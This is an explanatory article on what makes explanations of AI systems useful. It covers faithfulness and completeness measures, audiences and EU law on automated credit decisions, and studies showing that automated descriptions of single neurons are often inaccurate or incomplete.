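# What makes an explanation of an AI system useful to people

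## What is an explanation of an AI system, and how can it be judged?

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system behaves as it does. It may be a sentence, a picture, a table of numbers or a simpler model that imitates the original. A rejected loan applicant may want one to apply more successfully next time, a doctor may want one to check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and an engineer may want one to find the source of an error. The research field that produces these accounts is called explainable AI or interpretability.

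Legal demands for explanations predate the AI systems that now make them hard to meet. Amendments made in 1976 to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders who refuse credit to state their principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how lending has since expanded from simple scorecards to complex machine-learning models, to which the same duty applies. In the European Union, a customer whom an Austrian mobile-phone operator turned away over an automated credit score has a right to an explanation that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

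Explanations of an AI system differ in how accurately they describe the system (faithfulness), how much of what produces the behaviour they include (completeness), whether they describe it in large or small units (abstraction), and how many cases they hold for (generality). An explanation can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another.

### Neural networks and their parts

Most of these systems are neural networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes them as systems that learn a task directly from raw data, such as images or text, without a programmer writing in knowledge of the task. A network is a long chain of simple functions containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. A neuron is one unit in the chain, and its activation is the single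 number it outputs for a given input.

A single neuron can respond to several different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that they take to stand for one concept each. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction *v* in the space of activations. The inner product ⟨*v*, *r*⟩ measures how much of the feature a set of activations *r* contains. To compute it, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of *v* and adds up the results. Researchers commonly find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features.

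A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. They test the claim by activation patching. They run the network on an input that produces the behaviour and on an altered input that does not, then copy an internal activation from the first run into the second and see whether the behaviour returns.

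Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A "feature" here is a piece of the input, such as a word. In Camburu's example, a model gives four stars to the review "The movie was very good." An attribution might assign 3 to "good", 1 to "very" and 0 to the other words.

### Why the full calculation explains nothing

These tools are necessary because people can't learn what they need from the calculation itself, even though anyone with access to a network can inspect every number in it. Camburu observes that one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that led to it, but that this would be useless to a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study of what counts as explaining a network by its internal mechanisms, compare the researcher to a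 physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will. That physicist could still fail to understand the system the atoms make up.

In their view, the list of calculations lacks the right kind of compression. A pendulum's position over time fills a long table of measurements, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to regenerate the table and predict the next swing. Being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the document inside it but doesn't help anyone understand the document. The Court of Justice reached a similar position on legal grounds. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process would satisfy the Austrian customer's right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

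### Four properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish it from other qualities and to treat it as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods, call the same property soundness. They suggest measuring it by comparing the model's outputs with the explanation's, for example by rank correlation.

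An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. Camburu describes a pneumonia data set in which patients with asthma died less often than others. These patients were at higher risk, so they had received quicker and closer attention. A model trained on such records can learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. A faithful explanation of its predictions would then cite asthma as a reason for a lower predicted risk. That reasoning is medically wrong, and a hospital should know about it before using the model.

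An explanation is more complete when it includes more of what produces the behaviour. It can be accurate about the causes it names and still leave out others. Zhao describes a direct test that keeps the internal variables named in the explanation, replaces everything else with values from a neutral baseline, and checks whether the behaviour still occurs.

Researchers use the word "completeness" in at least three other ways. Sokol and Flach use it to mean how well an explanation generalises beyond the case it came from. Shanklin and colleagues note that other authors use it as a synonym for faithfulness. In work on feature attribution, it can mean that the scores sum to *m*(*x*) − *m*(*b*), the model's output on the input minus its output on a blank baseline. The scores of 3 and 1 for the four-star review are complete in this sense if the baseline output is zero, but they do not describe how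 the network combined the two words.

Abstraction is the degree to which an explanation leaves out low-level detail and describes larger units instead. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a neural network's implementation is matrix multiplication on chips, and people already know essentially everything about it formally. People lack understanding of the two higher levels, and a good low-level account may not provide it, just as physicists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. Formal tests exist for whether a high-level description matches the mechanism beneath it. The appropriate level can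 also be an everyday one. Sokol and Flach, for example, think an explanation of an automated medical diagnosis should by default refer to observable symptoms, not the underlying biological processes.

Generality is the range of inputs, settings or models for which an explanation holds. A local explanation covers a single prediction, a cohort explanation covers a subgroup, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Sokol and Flach propose measuring generality by dividing the number of cases the explanation applies to by the total number of cases. Explanations with wider coverage tend to be less accurate. Global methods often replace the network with a simpler model, and Camburu doubts that any simple model can capture all the irregularities a large network has learned, so a global explanation may be wrong about an individual prediction.

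### Convincing and faithful

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Readers who cannot see inside a model can easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness because they have little else to judge by, especially when the model explains its answers in ordinary language. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and yet miss the computations that influenced the output. Camburu searched for contradictions in the explanations that one model wrote for its answers and found many. She gives the example of a model that says in one explanation that an image contains a dog and in another that the same image does not. Each explanation could seem plausible alone. The contradiction shows that the explanations are unfaithful or that the model's decision process is flawed, but it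 does not show which.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports similar results for image models. Some training methods made explanations more plausible and, less consistently, more faithful. Another method made the models more robust to a misleading shortcut in the data, but the measured fidelity of their explanations fell. Fidelity therefore has to be measured separately. Even a high fidelity score does not show that the model relies on the right evidence, because an explanation can accurately describe a bad decision process.

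An explanation needs a test other than a reader's approval. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes a condition from the philosophy of science that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. One such check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have been about the model, however sensible it looks.

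However, checks that can refute an explanation do not all test the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out a few words as important. Sufficiency is how much the model's score falls when only those words are kept, and a small fall counts as faithful. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those words are removed, and a large fall counts as faithful.

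A toy model of Camburu's is enough to set the two against each other. It scores a film review 0.9 if the review contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. Consider two explanations of that score, each naming two words:

| Words named | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
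|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Sufficiency favours "very" and "good", the words that triggered the score. Comprehensiveness favours "nice" and "good", because removing them leaves the model with no other basis for the score. Neither measure is wrong, because a list of words could mean either that these words were enough to produce the score or that the score depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use has to determine which claim is meant, and that choosing a measure is therefore never a neutral technical step.

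### Matching the answers and matching the steps

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend only on the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is agreement in the steps between input and output. They define an explanation *E* as explanatorily faithful to a model *M* over some range of data to the extent that the intermediate activations *s*ᵢ that *E* gives for each layer *i* closely match *M*'s actual activations *x*ᵢ at that layer.

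Suppose two programs each take two whole numbers from 0 to 4 and return the remainder when their sum is divided by 5. One program does the addition and division. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 25 possible pairs. The explanation "It adds the numbers and keeps the remainder" predicts the right output for both programs but describes the steps of only one. This difference doesn't matter for predicting answers within the table, but it does matter to someone who wants to repair the program or know what will happen when a user enters a 7.

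The stricter standard assumes that the network contains an orderly procedure for an explanation to match, and it is useful to people only if humans can understand that procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi only conjecture that humans can, and they accept that a network may in places have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Their standard also covers only the network. People mostly deal with larger systems in which a network calls on software tools, produces several drafts or works alongside other networks, so a faultless explanation of the network can leave much of the system unexplained.

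### One loan model, three explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant's income minus debt is at least 20,000, but refuses everyone from one postcode. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 meet the income rule, and 40 of them live in that postcode. The model approves 560 people and refuses 440.

The bank publishes this explanation: "Income minus debt must be at least 20." Someone using it to predict the bank's decisions would expect 600 approvals and be right about 960 of 1,000 applicants, so the explanation is 96 per cent faithful when measured by outputs. All 40 errors concern people who meet the income rule but live in the postcode, and the bank rejects everyone in that group. A fairness auditor looks for exactly this kind of rule, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, but the explanation omits it and the high score makes the omission seem minor.

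The sentence is also ambiguous in the way Shanklin and colleagues describe. It is always true if read as a minimum requirement, because nobody gets a loan with less than 20, but it is false for 40 people if read as the whole rule. The bank could defend the weaker reading while its customers relied on the stronger one.

Now suppose that the bank runs the same rule as a neural network with 100,000 weights and publishes all of them. The list is complete and accurate, but an applicant could study it for a year without noticing that the postcode affects the decision. An auditor with a computer could load the weights, feed in pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, and watch the decision change. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the European ruling, criticises the Court on these grounds. It argues that mathematical methods can condense a complex system into something that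 customers, or at least experts in the field, can follow, and that denying access to the formula makes this impossible. The criticism is persuasive about what experts should receive, but it does not show that customers would be better off with the formula.

The third explanation is a letter to a refused applicant who earns 50, owes 35 and lives outside the postcode: "Your income minus your debt is 15, and it needed to be 20." The letter is accurate and gives the only cause of the refusal, and the applicant can act on it by paying off 5 of the debt. Sokol and Flach give a similar banking example, in which a reason based on the number of active loans is more useful to the customer than one based on age, because the customer can pay back a loan.

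| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Abstraction | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Right about 960 of 1,000 decisions | Omits the postcode | High | Claims all applicants, fails for 40 |
| Full list of weights | Exact in outputs and in steps | Total | None | All applicants |
| Letter to one applicant | Accurate for this decision | Names the only cause of this refusal | High | One applicant |

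The letter is useful only to the applicant it was written for. If someone with identical finances inside the postcode received the same letter, it would still be true, but that person could pay off the 5 and be refused again. Someone in the postcode who earns 60 and owes 30 already meets the income rule, so the only faithful reason for refusing them is their address. A letter giving debt as the reason would sound reasonable but be false. To prevent this, as Shanklin and colleagues explain, US rules require the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Otherwise, an innocuous reason could hide a protected characteristic. The rules do not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lawful notice can still be a very partial explanation.

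In a case this small, a better sentence can account for all 1,000 decisions and still be short: "Income minus debt must be at least 20, and we refuse everyone from this postcode." This works because the model has only one exception. A network trained on real records may have thousands of irregularities, and then any explanation short enough to read must leave most of them out. Zhao holds that a useful explanation must be faithful, legible and broad, and that no two of these are enough, but this doesn't settle how much of each is needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its recipient already has and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who must guarantee its behaviour. The applicant from outside the postcode needs only the letter. The auditor needs to know about the postcode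 exception, which the published rule omits. A developer told to remove that exception needs to know where in the network the postcode enters the decision, which even the corrected sentence doesn't show.

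## Who asks for explanations, and what for?

People ask for an explanation of an AI system when they have something to do with it, and what they have to do varies widely. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the actions it makes possible. They list five audiences, with an example of what each might do and the kind of explanation that would help:

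| Audience | Example of an action | Explanation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Find out why one application fails | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; improve a workflow | Explanations in the terms of their field |
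| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust their own behaviour | A broad rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce legal or transparency requirements | Summaries of the whole system |

Developers can change the model itself, so they can use very detailed explanations. Orgad and colleagues describe a robot-learning project in which researchers estimated how much each demonstration in the training data helped or harmed the robot's performance. By identifying the harmful demonstrations, they reached state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. A deployment engineer, who runs a model inside a particular application, may care more about when it will fail. Signals inside a network can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, and the application can then pass the question to another method.

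A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features of the scan, which a map of influential pixels doesn't show. An end user who has to accept or override a single output may need only a short reason and some indication of the model's confidence.

Policymakers and auditors share a row in the table, although their jobs differ. A legislator may need only a summary of the whole system. An auditor who suspects a particular lender has to look at individual decisions, because a summary can omit the harmful rule, as the bank's published rule omitted the postcode. Auditors may also need evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Orgad and colleagues consider the problem of producing such evidence largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

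### Knowledge and goals instead of job titles

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that roles are too coarse to describe the people who need explanations. The label "consumer" of a medical model, for example, covers both the doctor who prescribes a treatment and the patient who decides whether to accept it. The labels "expert" and "novice" place everyone on one scale, often of skill in machine learning, and ignore what people know from training in another field or from their own lives.

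Instead of using these labels, Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system. These distinctions can be used to describe people whom the usual labels miss. For example, medical practitioners in one interview study wanted a basic introduction to AI, but they already knew from working with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could propose test cases for the model.

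What someone wants from an explanation is a separate matter from what they know. The framework has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with standards or regulations
- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying that action to someone else
- finding out how it uses one's personal data
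- learning about the field it was trained on
- contesting a decision

These objectives aren't limited to particular professions. Members of the public can notice errors that a developer would never encounter, and lawyers or activists may contest a decision that affected someone else. Someone may also want an explanation only to learn about the field where a system is used. One person whom researchers interviewed had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance, but wanted it only to find out what makes a surgeon good.

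The most concrete level consists of five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discriminatory behaviour. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor might look for discrimination to decide whether to follow a recommendation, while a patient might look for it to challenge one. The patient may not understand the evidence that convinces the doctor.

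The milieu also affects what counts as a complete explanation. In Suresh and colleagues' view, an explanation of a loan model's biased output is incomplete if it describes the skewed training data but not the policies that skewed them, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. This standard is much broader than listing everything inside the model that affects the output. Knowing about those policies would help a campaigner who wants to change lending policy, but a developer could repair the model without that knowledge.

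Suresh and colleagues built the framework from existing literature to describe people, so it does not show that explanations designed with it work better. They did find a gap in that literature. Of 58 papers they coded, 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, while 12 described people with personal knowledge of the field in question, such as patients and other people a model makes decisions about.

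### Do people value different properties for different uses?

Two opinion surveys from 2022 suggest that they do. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with financial investments to rate twelve properties of explanations on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important". Each participant rated the same properties several times, for different uses of an AI system. Each specialist considered one of five applications, including medical diagnosis and hiring, and the online workers all considered an investment adviser. Before the survey, the workers learned the twelve definitions by comparing pairs of explanations from a film recommender.

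Three of the uses show how the ratings moved. The figures are averages over both groups:

| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the system can and can't do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 3.58 |
| Making a decision with its advice | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 | 3.09 |
| Auditing it | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 | 2.84 |

Completeness ranked third of the twelve properties for auditing but tenth for making a decision. Faithfulness had the highest average across all uses, but it ranked below comprehensibility for people getting to know a system. One participant said that leaving out some details could help newcomers. Another reasoned that someone improving a model would have the skill to work out why it behaves as it does, and so would have less need for an explanation that answers follow-up questions.

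These are opinions about imagined tasks, and people can be wrong about what would help them. The surveys also counted generality as part of completeness, so a high completeness rating for an imagined auditor could reflect either property. Liao and colleagues found that the specialists' ratings varied with the use but not significantly with the application. This is weak evidence that the application doesn't matter, because the 35 people were divided among five applications, with about seven for each.

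### How people explain things to one another

Research on human explanation suggests why a person making a decision might not want a complete explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. His survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science produced four findings.

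People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, with cognitive biases influencing the selection. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "most applicants like you fail to repay" is a poor explanation for refusing a loan unless the lender also says why they fail to repay. Explaining is part of a conversation or other social interaction, and the explainer adapts the explanation to what they think the other person already believes.

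Contrastive questions change what a complete answer must contain. Suppose a hospital's model decides how soon to treat patients by adding up points: 4 for low blood pressure, 3 for an abnormal heart trace, 2 for breathlessness and 1 for being over 65. Fewer than 3 points means routine care, 3 to 6 means urgent care, and 7 or more means immediate care. A 70-year-old with an abnormal heart trace and no other symptoms scores 4, so they get urgent care.

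If the patient asks "Why urgent and not routine?", the answer is the heart trace, without which the score would be 1. If a nurse asks "Why urgent and not immediate?", the answer is that the patient's blood pressure isn't low. If it were, the score would be 8. One factor is enough to answer each question. Age added one of the four points, but neither answer mentions it because a 60-year-old with the same results would score 3 and still get urgent care.

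But age does decide the outcome for some patients. A 70-year-old whose only symptom is breathlessness scores 3 and gets urgent care, while a 60-year-old with the same symptom scores 2 and gets routine care. Someone checking the model for age discrimination would not learn this from the two answers above. So an explanation can adequately answer a question about one case and still miss something important about the model.

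Selection also gives the explainer power. When several factors would each have changed the result, an organisation can name the least embarrassing one without saying anything false. It may also guess the wrong foil and answer a question the person wasn't asking. Follow-up questions partly remedy both problems. Respondents to Liao and colleagues' surveys valued them, rating interactivity (the ability of an explanation to answer further questions) at 4.06 for making decisions.

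The same respondents rated compactness only 3.09, which seems to conflict with the finding that people want a few selected causes. Perhaps people like a short answer when they have a specific question, but are reluctant to give up information when asked in advance what explanations should be like. Miller also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, such as why a system made a certain decision, and much less on explanations of general patterns. His findings therefore fit the applicant or the patient better than the auditor or developer, who needs to know how a model behaves across many cases.

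### What European law requires

Courts have had to decide how much of an automated decision a company must explain. The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned the Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit-assessment company that produced her score, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy. The explanation she received was short and easy to read, but it apparently didn't describe the process that led to the refusal.

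An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose much more. The expert's minimum list was CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

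The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects the right to express a view on it and to contest it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that people can't use these rights effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. It concluded that a company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A formula alone doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a step-by-step account, and a company can't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse.

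In the terms used for explanations of AI systems, "actually applied" requires faithfulness, "concise" limits completeness, and "intelligible" rules out an account that is too low-level. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could satisfy all three requirements by finding it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, with approval as the foil.

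The customer can't tell from a short explanation of this kind alone whether it is true, which was the problem that worried the Viennese court. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a general right to the formula. But a company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must submit that material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The same decision may therefore need a brief explanation for the customer and a much fuller one for an official who can check it.

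Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a trade body.

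It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 86 unchanged and kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application, so on paper the right already applies. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that classify systems as high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products.

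Under the transitional rules in the European Union's amendment, operators of high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules take effect generally have to comply with the Act only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require one if the decision was fully automated.

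## Why do explanations of single neurons serve few people?

The explanations that European law requires concern a decision about a person. Many researchers who study the inside of neural networks explain single neurons, a much smaller subject. Neurons are convenient to study because researchers don't have to train an extra tool to find them. The explanation is usually a phrase naming what the neuron responds to, such as "years" or "snow".

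A phrase that describes a neuron can be wrong. It can also be right about the neuron's strongest responses but leave out nearly everything else the neuron does. Even an accurate phrase may not answer any question that a user, auditor or developer has. Better descriptions could fix the first two problems but not the third.

### How a language model describes a neuron

Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand, which is far too slow for a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. The method has three steps:

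1. **Explain.** The researchers run many texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the excerpts that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 receives five of these as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with the neuron's activation beside it, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description and some new excerpts without the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
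3. **Score.** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose the description is "years" and a new excerpt reads "The bridge opened in 1932." GPT-4 would predict a high activation on "1932" and zero elsewhere. If the neuron activates on "bridge" instead, the description's score falls.

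Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than human-written ones, and the method worked less well on larger models.

Even a high score is hard to interpret. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods, point out that the score may reflect the simulating model's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes another risk: when the same model writes the description and makes the predictions, it may misunderstand a concept in the same way both times.

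### Is the description right?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

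To test the first half of the claim, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that the description covers and put each one into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the test inputs that the description covered (precision), and the description covered 50% of the neuron's activations (recall).

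One neuron was described as "years, specifically four-digit years". It activated on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also activated in a sentence about revamping a website, with no year in it. The descriptions had some value, since they scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall when paired with their own neurons and zero when paired with random ones. But within this top group, a higher score from GPT-4 did not indicate a more accurate description (the correlation was −0.1).

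Huang and colleagues explain how a false description can earn a high score. GPT-4's predictions were scored on only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". All five strong excerpts contain "2000", so they fit the description. The mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵, or about one in 2,000. Deliberately including "2001" in the test would reveal the mistake.

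Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30 per cent of those in the OpenAI data set contain the phrase "related to". Given a description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", readers could disagree about whether lasagne counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language or another formal notation instead. Researchers could then check them more strictly, but people who don't read code would lose the main advantage of ordinary language, which is that they can understand it.

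A neuron can also activate on a concept without influencing what the model does with it. Huang and colleagues tested for influence with a form of activation patching. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers grouped neurons by description, such as those for numbers, verbs or locations, and gave the model tasks that depended on these concepts, such as converting units or naming a country's capital.

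On most tasks, changing the neurons with the relevant descriptions had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons. The exception was number neurons, which had more effect than random ones but far less than neurons the researchers had picked by directly measuring which ones activated on the relevant words. So the network did contain neurons that influenced the answers, but a developer who used the descriptions to decide which weights to edit would have done little better than chance. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour.

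These results concern a small model from 2019 and descriptions from 2023. Today's language models may write better descriptions, but they would still have to describe each neuron in a few words, and many neurons do several unrelated things.

### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of activations instead of its own neuron.

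In an image-recognition network, a layer with only two neurons, *a* and *b*, could represent snow by the activations (1, 0), trains by (0, 1) and dogs by (0.7, 0.7). Neuron *a* would then activate strongly for snow and less strongly for dogs. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow neuron.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of feature values *f*:

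*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants, and *g* usually replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild *x*. Training adjusts both halves so that the rebuilt activations are close to the originals and only a few features are above zero for any one input. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will stand for a single concept.

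For the two-neuron layer, an encoder could calculate three features like this:

- snow = max(0, 2*a* − *b* − 1)
- trains = max(0, 2*b* − *a* − 1)
- dogs = max(0, 2.5*a* + 2.5*b* − 2.5)

| Image shows | Neuron *a* | Neuron *b* | Snow feature | Train feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A train | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A dog | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A train in snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

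In the first three rows, each feature matches one concept, but neither neuron does. In the last row, the encoder misclassifies a train in snow as a dog, because the activations for snow and trains add up to a stronger version of the dog pattern. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together.

People find features easier to recognise than neurons, at least in image models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers. Participants saw the images that most activated a neuron or a feature, and had to find the pattern they shared in new images. They were consistently better at this with features, which came from sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

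But someone still has to describe a sparse autoencoder's features, and researchers commonly do this with the same steps of explaining, simulating and scoring that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the activations rebuilt from these features only approximate the original ones, so part of the network's behaviour ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret.

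### How much of the behaviour does it cover?

A description based on a neuron's strongest activations can be correct and still miss most of the neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron's activation to zero, recorded how much the network's performance changed on each image, and repeated this for every neuron. (In this kind of network, they count a channel, which applies the same pattern detector all over the image, as one neuron.) They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the changes:

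| Images included | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03 per cent) | 0.26 per cent |
| Top 100 (0.2 per cent) | 1.5 per cent |
| Top 10 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Top 50 per cent | 77 per cent |

One popular method of describing neurons looks at only the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and another looks at the top 100. Each of the top 15 matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, but 15 are too few to account for much.

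The omitted images can show something quite different. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. "Snow" would accurately describe its strongest activations but would not help someone find out why the network had confused two breeds of dog. Other neurons are more uniform, such as neuron 140, which responded mostly to birds at all activation levels, though the kind of bird varied by level.

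Even a full description of one neuron covers only a small part of what its layer does. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. A principal component is a direction that combines many neurons. The first is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most from image to image, the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the activations of two neurons always rise and fall together, one component can describe both.

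Dey and colleagues measured completeness in two ways. First, they calculated how much of the variation in a layer's activations a given number of components or neurons accounted for. In layer fc1, 42 components accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. Second, they removed components or neurons one after another and measured how many images the network still classified correctly. In most layers, removing the components with the most variation reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variation.

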